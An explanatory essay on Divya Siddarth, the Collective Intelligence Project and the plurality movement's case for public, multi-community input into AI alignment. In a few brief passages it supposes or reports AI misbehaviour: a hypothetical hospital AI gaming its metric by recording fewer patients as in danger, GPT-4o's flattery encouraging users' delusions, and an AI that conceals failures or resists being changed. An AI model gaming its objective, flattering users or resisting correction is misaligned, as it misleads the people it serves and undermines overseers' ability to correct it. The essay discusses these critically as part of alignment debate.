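# Divya Siddarth on pluralism and plural technology in AI alignment

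## Who is Divya Siddarth, and what is the plurality movement?

Divya Siddarth is a political economist and technologist who co-founded and directs the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence how companies build and govern artificial intelligence. Her work concerns AI alignment, the task of making an AI system act according to the intentions or values of some person or group. She believes that AI should answer to the values of many communities, and that open, repeated public processes should establish what those values are. This view is closely tied to plurality, a movement that wants technology to support cooperation across social differences. Its best-known figures are the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister.

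Siddarth graduated from Stanford in 2018 with a degree in computational decision analysis, according to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). She was a political economist and social technologist in Microsoft's Office of the Chief Technology Officer, and held positions at Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute and Harvard's Safra Center. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Divya Siddarth* page adds that she has been a researcher in residence at the RadicalXChange Foundation, a think tank that Weyl founded, and that she began a doctorate at Oxford in October 2024. The page still lists Microsoft as a current employer, but CIP and the Journal of Democracy's *Divya Siddarth* note both list that job as past. The Journal of Democracy note also places her at Harvard's GETTING-Plurality Lab, part of a research network on technology and democracy.

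She founded CIP with Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at DeepMind, and by March 2023 she was listing it as her affiliation on papers. TIME reported in 2024 that the founders worried that advanced AI takes so much hardware, data and talent that only the richest companies and their partners can build it, which leaves ordinary people without a say. Siddarth and Huang also spent a period at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), where Siddarth led work on AI and democracy and the two set up a program to ask the public which risks the institute should test for in new AI models. Huang left CIP's staff in September 2024 for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and sits on CIP's board. Siddarth remains executive director.

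### Whose values?

Developers often describe their goal as AI "aligned to human values", which leaves open whose values they mean. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot how to keep a relationship secret from religious parents. Some families would want the chatbot to protect the teenager's privacy, and others would want it to urge honesty. Both answers express human values, and every household that uses the model gets whichever one the developer trains into it. Better data about people's values would not settle which answer to choose, because it would show the same disagreement.

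In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at DeepMind, Tang distinguishes two kinds of alignment that are often conflated. "Vertical alignment" concerns whether an AI loyally serves its principal, the person or organization it works for. "Horizontal alignment" concerns whether AI systems help people cooperate. A perfectly loyal AI could still do harm, since a million loyal assistants can each advance their owner's interests at everyone else's expense.

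Pluralism is the view that people hold differing, legitimate values that no one can reduce to a single scale, and that institutions and technology should leave room for them. Taiwan's argument over same-sex marriage, as Tang tells it, is an example. One side was defending the rights of individuals (*hūn*) and the other the kinship between families (*yīn*). A poll that placed everyone on a line from "for" to "against" would have missed this. Once both sides understood the difference, it became possible to pass a law that let two individuals marry without making their families kin.

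### What plurality opposes and proposes

Weyl came to pluralism from economics, after giving up several earlier positions. His field is mechanism design, which looks for rules (for an auction or a vote, say) under which self-interested people will produce a good collective result. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) criticized the view that experts should run most of government, a view he had absorbed early in his career. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) criticized the book he was best known for, *Radical Markets*, written with Eric Posner.

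Two years later, Weyl (2022) stated the position in positive terms in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, which defines pluralism as a social philosophy that "recognizes and fosters the flourishing of and cooperation between" diverse social and cultural groups. On the institutional side, Weyl holds that groups matter in their own right. He rejects theories that start from isolated individuals, which people often use to justify capitalism, and theories that start from one overarching whole, such as the nation. On the epistemic side, which concerns knowledge, he denies that any single rational method can find the best social order. He points out that economics and sociology start from contradictory assumptions, and he expects more from bridges between such fields than from a theory that would replace them.

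Weyl acknowledges that giving groups political standing has an ugly history. The statistician Corrado Gini designed a system for Mussolini that replaced the Italian parliament with representation mainly by industry. Weyl therefore requires that the set of recognized groups be able to change, that groups answer to their members, and that the arrangement aim at cooperation.

Most of the essay's technical argument supports a principle Weyl calls "cooperation across diversity". A proposal with support from several different groups deserves more credence than one with equally many supporters from a single group. He starts from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If many voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is very likely to be right. But members of the same political tribe do not judge independently and tend to make the same mistakes.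 Fifty supporters from one tribe may therefore provide little more information than a handful would. A shared error is less likely to explain their agreement if the fifty come from five tribes that rarely agree.

Weyl reaches a similar conclusion about quadratic voting, in which one token from each of 1,000 people counts as much as a million tokens from one person. This extra weight for broad support corrects for free riding, people's tendency to give too little to projects they share with many others. But close friends and members of the same group already care about one another's interests, so the method over-corrects in their favor. Weyl suggests reducing the extra weight for people who are socially close.

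All of this requires somebody to decide who counts as close to whom. Weyl himself warns that people with technical knowledge could design apparently neutral rules that favor their own interests. In 2022 he could only hope that a few rules would turn out to work well under many different assumptions, leaving little room for such manipulation. He thought legitimacy might be a harder problem, since the public may not accept rules it finds too complicated to follow.

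In *Plurality*, written with a community of contributors, Weyl and Tang present the idea as a path between techno-libertarianism and centralized control of AI. In the book's *What is ⿻?*, they briefly define it as "technology for collaboration across social difference". (They use the symbol, a character of two overlapping squares, as a name for the idea.) They argue that libertarians and technocrats both mistakenly see only individuals and a social whole, while disagreeing about how much authority each should have. In the case of AI, a strict individualist would let each customer decide how a chatbot should behave, and a central planner would give that decision to one authority. A pluralist would give churches, towns and professions a standing of their own, let them decide the questions that mainly concern their members, and look for rules they can all accept where their interests meet.

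The chapter divides plurality into a description, a value and a program:

- The description, which Weyl and Tang associate with the philosopher Hannah Arendt, is that overlapping group memberships make up both society and personal identity.
- The value comes from the political philosopher Danielle Allen. Diversity is the fuel of social progress, and societies succeed largely by harnessing it before it explodes into conflict.
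- The program is Tang's: digital technology should be the engine that does the harnessing. Tang's ministerial title contained the word *shuwei* (數位), which in Taiwan can mean both "digital" and "plural".

The program does not follow from the other two. Someone can agree that people have overlapping loyalties, and that this is good, and still doubt that software can turn those loyalties into cooperation. Weyl and Tang's main example is Taiwan's use of an online platform called Polis.

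### How Polis works

Polis is open-source software for finding out what a large group of people thinks. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), several of whom work for the organizations behind the software, describe the method in detail in *Polis*. An organizer poses a question and can add some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit short statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to one another's statements.

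The software keeps the votes in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as 1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0. If a participant hasn't seen a statement, the software fills in that statement's average. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then compresses the grid into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly. The groups are based only on votes, not on age, party or religion.

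Polis then scores each statement for what Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. For every group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees:

(1 + number in the group who agreed) ÷ (2 + number in the group who voted)

It multiplies these estimates, so the score is high only when every group tends to agree. Suppose a conversation has 80 people in group A and 20 in group B. If 78 people in A and 2 in B agree with a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores 79/82 × 3/22, or about 0.13. If 56 people in A and 14 in B agree with another, it has only 70% support but scores 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. Polis ranks the second statement far higher because most people in each group agree with it. This is very close to Weyl's "cooperation across diversity", although the first version of Polis came ten years before that essay.

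The best-known use of Polis came in 2015, when Uber's arrival in Taiwan set its supporters against taxi drivers. Tang and other civic technologists opened a Polis conversation, and participants gradually reworded their statements to attract more votes. MIT Technology Review reported that they ended with seven statements that almost everyone approved. (Tang later gave the number as nine, in Accelerating AI Ethics' *AI and Democracy* (2025), an Oxford podcast.) One of the seven was that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime. Few people would oppose that, and scoring statements by agreement tends to reward statements like it. Others were more specific, for example that drivers should be free to join several fleets. Tang then took the results into face-to-face talks with Uber, the taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted regulations along those lines.

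Tang also connects this way of working, described as one part of a broader democratic renewal, with a rise in public trust in Taiwan's government from 9% in 2014 to over 70% in 2020. The figures are weak evidence for Polis because Tang said on the Oxford podcast that the 9% was the approval rating of the president at the time, and Taiwan had a different president by 2020.

### How Siddarth, Weyl and Tang are connected

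Siddarth's career overlaps with Weyl's in at least three places. According to Microsoft, Weyl worked in the same Office of the Chief Technology Officer as Siddarth, founded RadicalXChange and advises Harvard's GETTING-Plurality network. The Harvard Gazette reported that Danielle Allen leads that network and that CIP is one of its partners. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* page also lists CIP as a collaborator of Weyl's current research group.

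They also co-wrote "How AI Fails Us", a 2021 paper against the pursuit of autonomous machines that surpass humans. In *Plural Publics*, Jain, Siddarth and Weyl (2023) warn that generative AI can take words, voices and images out of the context that gave them meaning, as when scammers clone a relative's voice from an online clip. They want many "publics", channels where everyone knows the context of a message and knows that the others know it too, whereas most work on privacy treats a fact as either private or public. (In CIP's work on alignment, "a public" instead means the defined group of people whose values a process collects, such as US adults.) Jain and colleagues suggest tools such as messages whose authenticity an outsider cannot verify, but concede that criminals could use them too.

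Weyl, Siddarth and Tang later wrote *Prosocial Media* with three co-authors (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). A social media feed does not show who else is seeing a post or agreeing with it, so users can easily mistake the opinion of a narrow community for a general one. *Prosocial Media* proposes labelling posts with the communities that accept them or split over them, and promoting posts that bridge divisions or represent each side fairly. Communities could pay subscriptions to give such posts more weight.

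Tang is a senior research fellow at CIP and convened a national assembly with the organization on deepfake scam advertisements in Taiwan. In August 2025, Tang and Siddarth discussed their shared work on the Possible podcast episode *Audrey Tang and Divya Siddarth on Outfitting Democracy for the AI Era*. The *Plurality* chapter *Augmented Deliberation* counts CIP as part of the movement, but overstates what it has achieved. The chapter says Anthropic sourced the principles for its Claude 3 model through Polis, whereas TIME reported that Anthropic had added one principle from the public to its existing list.

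The three differ mostly in where they would start. Weyl tends to look for a better market or voting rule, and his group at Microsoft is designing a market that would pay people for the data AI companies train on. Tang puts more weight on practice, and compares letting AI deliberate for us to sending a robot to the gym to lift weights for us. In the DeepMind talk, Tang draws on the care ethics of the political theorist Joan Tronto and imagines many small AI systems, each looking after a particular place or community, with limited resources and no permission to expand. In *Democratization*, Tang (2026) applies the same idea to countries. A country that owns its chips but runs models with the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing has, in Tang's phrase, given up "the sovereignty of alignment".

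Siddarth focuses on getting public input into the models that companies are already building. In All Tech Is Human's *Divya Siddarth profile interview*, she calls for "leverage points in AI development for public input" and cites CIP research in which one in three adults used AI for emotional support every week. Besides the ethical case, she argues that involving people at scale produces better and more robust systems. Tang also works with AI companies, and CIP also runs Weval, a platform where communities write their own tests for AI models, so Siddarth and Tang differ in degree. But Siddarth's approach depends more on the companies' consent. She and Huang had to persuade Anthropic to take part in their 2023 experiment, and Anthropic decided what to do with the results.

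## Why does Siddarth reject a single target for alignment?

Siddarth rejects two kinds of single target for AI companies. The first is one goal for their technology, such as a machine that outperforms people at most work. The second is one statement of human values for that machine to pursue. *How AI Fails Us*, a Harvard discussion paper from December 2021, argues against the first. Siddarth is the first of its seven authors, who include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist James Evans, Danielle Allen and Weyl. They write that they disagree on many things, so the paper is a poor guide to Siddarth's exact views. She argued against a single statement of values herself, in a talk a year later.

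### Competition, autonomy and centralization

In the paper, Siddarth and colleagues criticize what they call "actually existing AI". The phrase echoes "actually existing socialism", which people used to distinguish real socialist states from the socialist ideal. It refers to the kind of AI the largest labs were funding and building: autonomous systems meant to surpass humans, directed by a small group. Siddarth and colleagues object to using techniques such as large neural networks to exceed human abilities as fast as possible, not to the techniques themselves.

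Siddarth and her co-authors find three commitments in the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI lab. One is competition with humans, which means measuring progress by whether a machine can match a person at some task. They think this directs research toward the least useful level of ability. A machine that is much worse than people at a job replaces nobody, and one that is much better can make new things possible. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which helps medical researchers with something people do badly. Around human level, however, a small improvement can put many people out of work while adding little to what they already produced.

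Their economic evidence comes mostly from Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo. From 1947 to 1987, technology created new tasks for American workers about as fast as it took old ones away. After that, it took tasks away faster than it created them. Automation accounts for an estimated 50 to 70% of the later rise in wage inequality. They concede that this automation didn't use the tools people now call AI, although they trace it to an earlier form of the same ambition. The figures are therefore evidence about automation in general, and only indirectly about language models.

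Autonomy, another of the commitments, is the ambition to build machines that work without human input or oversight. The authors treat the third commitment, centralization, as a result of the other two. A lab that shows its success by how much a machine can do unaided has a reason to put as much money and computing power into the machine as it can, and to involve few people. They point to a $1 billion investment that Microsoft made through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They estimate that this is about as much money per employee as at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. The point about the lab's incentives is more convincing than this comparison, which reveals little about power because Gosplan was allocating resources for a whole country and OpenAI was developing a language model.

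### "Against autonomy and alignment"

The paper's main argument about alignment begins with the claim that intelligence is social. If intelligence is the capacity to solve useful problems and plan toward goals, the paper argues, it belongs mainly to groups and cultures. For example, anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly when they had no institutions for sharing and remembering what they learned.

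The paper also makes an argument from computation. Recording one student's preferences over every possible course schedule for a single term, without simplifying them, would take more storage than all the computers on Earth have. No system can exactly optimize a goal that complicated, and a system will usually do better by communicating with others that have their own knowledge and computing power.

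An autonomous system that ignores this is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a system that optimizes a measure to over-pursue whatever it measures. The paper's example is a social media company that maximizes clicks, which are easy to count but correlate poorly with customer satisfaction. Some made-up numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose a news site can set the sensationalism of its headlines, *s*, anywhere from 0 to 10. For every 100 visitors:

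- the number who click is 20 + 5*s*
- the share of those who are glad they clicked is 1 − *s*/10
- the number of satisfied readers is therefore (20 + 5*s*)(1 − *s*/10)

At *s* = 0 the site gets 20 clicks and 20 satisfied readers. At *s* = 3 it gets 35 clicks and 24.5 satisfied readers, which is the highest number of satisfied readers possible. Clicks and satisfied readers rise together up to this point, but optimizing harder for clicks then leaves fewer readers satisfied. At *s* = 6 the site gets 50 clicks and is back to 20 satisfied readers. A system that maximizes clicks will keep going to *s* = 10, where 70 people click and all of them regret it.

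An editor who heard readers' complaints would probably have stopped well before 10. Siddarth and colleagues propose roughly this remedy for AI, in the form of systems with limited goals that remain part of a network of people who can notice when something is going wrong. They also see a contradiction in the labs' position. The labs' research program calls for powerful autonomous AI, even though a standard illustration of its dangers is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

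Societies express their values through norms, law and politics. Finally, the authors argue that if AI is to follow those values, its developers must first align their process with these institutions. They approve of a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine stays uncertain about its goals and keeps checking with people, but note that such a machine is less autonomous. They would also go further, because people are uncertain about their own goals and work them out by talking to one another. A machine that checked with one user at a time would miss most of those conversations.

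The steps are less closely connected than the paper suggests. Goodhart's law would hold even if intelligence were not social, and the alignment researchers the paper criticizes worry about it too. It can also affect public processes. A developer that maximized Polis's consensus score, which already favors bland statements, could end up with little but bland statements. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to limit how hard a system optimizes, regardless of who chose the goal. The argument for consulting many communities depends on the last step, about where values come from.

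### AI as central planning

Some people in the field promise that concentrated investment in AI will benefit everyone, and some warn that a badly controlled superintelligence could destroy humanity. Siddarth and colleagues observe that both views lead to a small group controlling the most important technology. They compare this with Soviet planning. The planners could not see or act on all the local details their plans depended on, and in practice people lower down made many of the decisions. Where planners did get their way, they tended to pursue narrow targets too far. Siddarth and colleagues give the example of giant cities where nobody wanted to live.

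They rewrite the labs' mission statements to make the comparison vivid. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said the company aimed to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. They change this to "Solve central planning, and trust the central planners" to do the rest. They reason that if machines do most of the economically valuable work, whoever directs the machines directs most of the economy.

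This comparison implies that a central planner doesn't know enough to plan well, and that even a well-informed planner will apply the planner's own values. The authors describe AI developers as a highly homogeneous group. Both claims assume that control is central, but AI companies compete, and a customer who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. Soviet citizens could not switch planners. The authors reply, in effect, that competition won't help if every competitor has the same aim. They call the AI race between the West and China a false one because either winner would leave the decisions to a technical elite.

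### Digital plurality

The authors refuse to name one correct alternative, since that would repeat the mistake. They describe "digital plurality", a collection of approaches that support many different human goals within the limits of human rights. It has three commitments:

- **Complementarity:** technology should work with existing people and institutions, and should not aim to replace them.
- **Participation:** technology should help people deliberate about what they want as much as it helps them get it.
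- **Mutualism:** different approaches should develop side by side and build on one another.

Their examples include Wikipedia, Taiwan's digital democracy and the work of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to use computers to "augment" human intellect and demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows in 1968. They admit that they cannot measure the combined value of these projects, partly, they say, because nobody has tried. This leaves a gap in their argument, since they criticize AI for being unproductive.

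Siddarth and her coauthors consider safety and alignment research crucial for as long as the big labs hold so much power, but they compare relying on it to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. By that standard, Siddarth's later work with AI companies also reforms the existing system rather than replacing it.

### No single utility function

In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, a talk at a conference on reimagining democracy, Siddarth recalled safety researchers telling her that aligning a superintelligence is very hard because nobody knows what "human values" are. She agreed that it is hard, but said that law, contracts, elections and even markets exist to deal with exactly this problem. She called them "pluralistic, not unitary", and said that "of course we'll never determine the one utility function for humanity". A utility function gives every outcome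 a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, so that a machine can look for the best one.

Siddarth didn't offer a proof, but one of Condorcet's results supports her. Suppose three families are choosing how a chatbot should respond to a teenager with a secret. One ranks privacy first, then honesty, then referral to a counselor. Another ranks honesty first, then the counselor, then privacy. The third ranks the counselor first, then privacy, then honesty. Two of the three prefer privacy to honesty, two prefer honesty to the counselor, and two prefer the counselor to privacy. A utility function can't rank options in a circle, so any function the chatbot follows will overrule a majority on at least one comparison.

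Voting runs into the same cycle, but a legislature doesn't need a complete ranking of outcomes to pass a law, and the losers can campaign to change it. Siddarth proposes eliciting values "across domains and tasks", allowing conflict over them, and then carrying out what each process decides. The rules for an AI that helps allocate kidneys could be set by different people, through a different process, than the rules for one that helps with homework.

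Siddarth used a real case to show how much time public participation can take. In the United States, a ten-year process with expert advice, audits and deliberative panels gave the public a say in the algorithm that matches donated kidneys with patients. She quoted a quip she attributed to Oscar Wilde, that the trouble with socialism is that it takes up too many evenings, and concluded that such a process suits only a few high-stakes decisions. She hoped language models could help with the rest, for example by summarizing views and drafting statements that different groups might accept.

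General-purpose models make it harder to give each domain its own rules. A conversation about a teenager's secret relationship may involve health, privacy, religion and the law within a few minutes. Somebody has to decide which domain the conversation belongs to and which rules take priority when they conflict. When a company trains one model for everyone, the company usually makes those decisions.

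### Does technical alignment come first?

Many alignment researchers would say that all of this skips the hardest part, which is making a system pursue a goal as people meant it. Even if every community agreed that a hospital's AI should schedule the patients in most danger first, a badly trained system might learn to improve its results by recording fewer patients as being in danger. The developer couldn't learn how to prevent this from a vote or a law.

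On this view, alignment requires a general method for making an AI carry out a particular task as people intended, not a definition of the good. Markets, regulation and public pressure can then settle which tasks people give the AI, as they do with other technologies. Researchers have made this objection to another case for pluralism, which urged the field to learn from Confucian and Buddhist philosophy, but it also applies to Siddarth's. *How AI Fails Us* contains no method for making a powerful system do what anybody intends, apart from keeping the system limited.

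A pluralist can answer that the phrase "in the way people intended" already involves values. A personal assistant needs common sense about what is rude, unfair or intrusive, and communities differ on all three. The usual reply is that an AI can be safe without getting these judgments exactly right. A small error may be disastrous if a system maximizes some definition of the good, but a system that does limited tasks with ordinary common sense can make small mistakes, as people do, without disastrous results.

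The two sides are fairly close, since Siddarth and colleagues also prefer limited systems to relentless optimizers. They disagree about whether the political question can wait for a technical solution. The objection is right that pluralism doesn't solve the technical problem. But companies are releasing models before anyone has solved it, and every release already contains choices about values. A complete technical solution would make the political question more urgent, because an AI that reliably obeys gives more power to whoever instructs it.

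Tang accepts that both vertical (loyalty) and horizontal (cooperation) alignment matter. In the DeepMind talk, Tang argued that good governance gives a society leverage even when technical alignment is imperfect, because people can see, contest and reverse failures. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* page, which draws on Tang's ideas, likewise says that such approaches can "complement and enrich" traditional alignment work.

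Elsewhere, Tang goes further and says that horizontal methods can "easily" rectify vertical risks, including the risk of losing control of an AI. Tang's example is Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X when users from opposing camps approve of a note. This shows that rival groups can agree on a correction, but not that they could correct an AI that concealed its failures or resisted being changed. The more modest claim is preferable because reversing a failure depends on the AI accepting the correction, which is itself a matter of vertical alignment.

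### Has progress in AI overtaken the argument?

In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues called the pursuit of general, autonomous AI unproductive, and many of them thought artificial general intelligence was too poorly defined to be worth opposing. By late 2026, general-purpose models were solving famous open problems and helping to build their own successors. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from almost nothing in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision.

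On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running four such checks, which found no errors.

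The proof partly fits the complementarity that the 2021 paper recommends. Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof also relies on results published by other mathematicians. But Claude is a general-purpose model, and in 2021 people were much better than machines at proving theorems. The paper had praised AlphaFold for working where computers were already ahead. It underestimated how productive the other approach would be, at least for science. The proof doesn't settle the paper's separate concern about workers' wages.

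The claim that intelligence is social has held up better, though it now supports a different conclusion. Evans, one of the seven authors, also co-wrote *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It found that these models do well on hard problems partly because they simulate a conversation among several perspectives, which question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this behavior, accuracy improved. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) accept that AI may bring an explosion of intelligence, but expect it to be "plural" and "social", growing like a city rather than a single giant mind.

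In 2021 the social nature of intelligence was a reason to doubt that autonomous AI would work. But intelligence can be social without involving people. The debate inside a reasoning model has no humans in it, and *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Evans and colleagues want people to stay involved, and propose "institutional alignment", in which AI systems and humans fill defined roles, as judges and attorneys do in a court, and check one another. The nature of intelligence does not guarantee that anyone will adopt this institutional design.

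The comparison with central planning now only partly holds up. AI weakens the argument that planners know too little, because it could read millions of complaints that a Soviet planner would never have seen. The argument about values is unaffected, because better information does not remove disagreement. Goodhart's law matters more as systems become more capable, since a stronger optimizer pushes a measure further past the point where it is useful.

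In a later interview with All Tech Is Human, Siddarth still preferred a different goal, saying she wanted to move from artificial general intelligence to "augmented collective intelligence", in which AI amplifies human agency. But her argument about who should decide no longer depends on the prediction that general AI will disappoint, and the technology's success has made that argument stronger. The 2021 paper warned that autonomy would let fewer people direct more resources. By August 2026, Huamani reports, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering. The company said it was publishing such figures to give society "an opportunity to decide how to use this information", but publishing them doesn't give people outside the company a vote on what the agents build.

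## Whose values does Siddarth think AI should follow?

Siddarth thinks AI should follow the values of the people each decision affects, so different groups should set the rules for different places and purposes. In *AI + Democracy* (2025), a talk published by the safety organization FAR.AI, she wanted public input to "create federated value structures so different places can have different policies". "Federated" suggests something like a federal state, where local governments decide local matters under some common rules. She did not say which matters are local, or who decides when two groups want different things from the same model.

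In each of CIP's projects, the organizers choose a public, such as US adults, the people of Taiwan or a community of former prisoners, ask its members to vote or deliberate, and turn the answers into something a developer can use. Some projects repeat the process, which lets people change their minds. But the projects don't provide a rule for choosing the public, and that choice can decide the result. A vote on how chatbots should discuss abortion would come out differently in Texas, in Ireland and in the world as a whole.

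Siddarth said in the talk that democracy should reconcile conflicting values, gather information that no central authority has, and constrain concentrated power. She thinks public input helps with the first two because it can reveal where people disagree and help define contested words such as "unbiased", since an AI is hardly unbiased if most people feel it takes sides. She thinks public input does little to constrain power because the people consulted usually have no leverage, and she said of CIP's own projects that "all of these things we did voluntarily."

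### Progress, participation and safety

In the whitepaper that introduced the organization, the Collective Intelligence Project argued that people who try to govern powerful technologies tend to assume they must sacrifice progress, participation or safety. It called this the "transformative technology trilemma" and described three ways of failing:

- Capitalist acceleration sacrifices safety for progress. People take part only as customers and investors, while start-ups might, for example, use gene editing on dangerous pathogens.
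- Authoritarian technocracy sacrifices participation for safety, by trusting a few institutions with dangerous technology. CIP's example is China's zero-Covid policy, which ended in protests and an abrupt reversal.
- Shared stagnation sacrifices progress for participation. Communities gain more say, but society underinvests in things like nuclear power and new drugs.

CIP wanted a "fourth path" that achieves all three goals. The whitepaper shows that various camps accept these trade-offs, but it doesn't show that anyone can avoid them. Where a trade-off is unavoidable, CIP wants good information about outcomes and people's preferences to guide it. Participation is therefore both a goal and CIP's way of choosing between the other two.

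The whitepaper had two programs. The first was "value elicitation", or finding out what groups of people want. The second was to redesign the institutions that build technology, starting with a "CI corporation" that would cap investors' returns. CIP argued that understanding people's values was not enough without institutions that could act on them. CIP has since worked mostly on the first program, which leaves the ownership of AI companies unchanged.

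### What "democratizing AI" means

AI companies often say they are democratizing AI when they mean that more people can use it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya et al., 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, or influence over its governance. Elizabeth Seger wrote most of the paper, and Siddarth, one of its five authors, conceived the section on profits.

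Democratic use of AI can conflict with democratic governance of it. For example, an AI that discovers drugs can also discover poisons, and few people besides pharmaceutical researchers need direct access to it. A public that understood this might vote to restrict access to it and share the resulting medicines widely. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, since wider access is good only if the people it affects would want it.

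Siddarth uses nearly the same list on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, with "benefits" in place of profits. She wants to prevent large inequalities from arising, rather than rely only on redistributing money afterwards.

Siddarth thinks, roughly, that the public should say what it wants from AI and experts should work out whether a model provides it. Her example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered users so much that it encouraged some of their delusions. Developers had trained such models by asking many people which of two responses they preferred, and people tend to prefer the flattering one. Siddarth doesn't expect ordinary people to know how to test a model for flattery, but she finds that, given enough time, they have clear and nuanced views about what they want for themselves, their children and their communities.

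The example could also support a more skeptical conclusion, since the flattery came from asking people what they liked. Siddarth answers that the companies asked a shallow question and optimized for the result. A person who enjoys a compliment in one conversation may not want a chatbot that flatters everyone for years. But somebody has to decide how much praise is too much before an expert can test for it, so the technical work includes some of the value judgments that Siddarth wants to leave to the public.

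### Why she works with the companies

In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues warned that work on safety and ethics could legitimize the path the big labs were already taking. From 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. CIP's *Democracy and AI* (2025) lists both companies among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders.

Siddarth said on the podcast that power over AI is concentrated, and "that's just the world we have to build collective intelligence within". CIP can work with companies, help governments that are trying to restrain them, or build a coalition outside both. She wants governments to be able to evaluate and audit models themselves, and more of the underlying data and computing power to be in public hands. But she wouldn't want national models to replace all the private ones, because something can be public without being run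 by the state.

She had also moved away from the 2021 paper's doubts about general AI. On the podcast, Siddarth said that AI that works across many domains is clearly better at a lot of crucial tasks, and she expected strong general models that people would adapt to their own contexts. CIP's "community models" work this way. Members of a group propose values and vote on them, and the values with enough support become a constitution, a written list of principles that CIP uses to further train an existing open language model. Former prisoners and their allies, for instance, could ask for a model that never advises calling the police. If most communities get their AI this way, they will depend on models that others built and will find it hard to avoid the companies that build them.

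This explains the change of strategy, but the 2021 worry remains. A company can consult the public, adopt only the suggestions it likes, and advertise the result as democratic. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, called this "democracy washing" on the podcast, and hoped to prevent it with tools that are cheap, quick and clearly produce better outcomes. But a company would adopt such tools out of self-interest, so a harder test is whether it ever follows a public request it would rather refuse.

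### How far do people's values differ?

The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP's) main evidence that values differ is Global Dialogues, a survey it runs about every two months. Each round asks around 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries to state and explain their opinions about AI. CIP recruits them through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online research. For 2025, CIP reported a total of more than 6,000 people in *How the World Lives with AI* but more than 10,000 in its review of the year.

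The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines findings from three rounds between March and August 2025. It reports that 42.8% of participants used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least weekly, and 15% daily. Nearly one in five thought a romantic relationship with an AI was acceptable, and more than one in ten would consider having one. Regional differences were largest over AI's effect on personal relationships, where agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America.

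Siddarth said in the FAR.AI talk that religious people were much more opposed to relationships with AI. A separate cross-cultural study, *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026), also found large differences between countries, with 20% to 59% of people using AI this way. But it found that religious people were more positive about such support. The two findings are compatible, since someone may welcome emotional support from a chatbot and still object to a romantic relationship with one.

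CIP's conclusion that this variation "proves that top-down, universal AI governance will fail" is too strong, because the same survey found a lot of agreement. About 90% of participants worried about children becoming emotionally dependent on AI, and over 70% wanted schools and parents to discourage such bonds. A common rule to protect children might be popular almost everywhere, even if one on adult romance would not be.

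The regional figures are also very uncertain. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's people, so a proportional sample of 1,058 would include about ten Central Asians. One person's answer would move the region's result by about ten percentage points.

Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, examined the problem from inside CIP. The index compares each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the population, *q*, and adds up the differences over all groups:

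1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

A perfect match scores 1. Suppose half a country's people live in cities, but city dwellers make up 80% of a survey. The urban and rural shares are each off by 0.3, so the survey scores 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. The researchers can correct the imbalance by giving rural answers more weight, but they then rely heavily on a few people. To measure this effect, they divide the number of answers by Σ *q*²/*p*, where *q* is a group's share of the population and *p* is its share of the survey. Here the sum is 0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2, or about 1.56, so 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 640 from a balanced sample.

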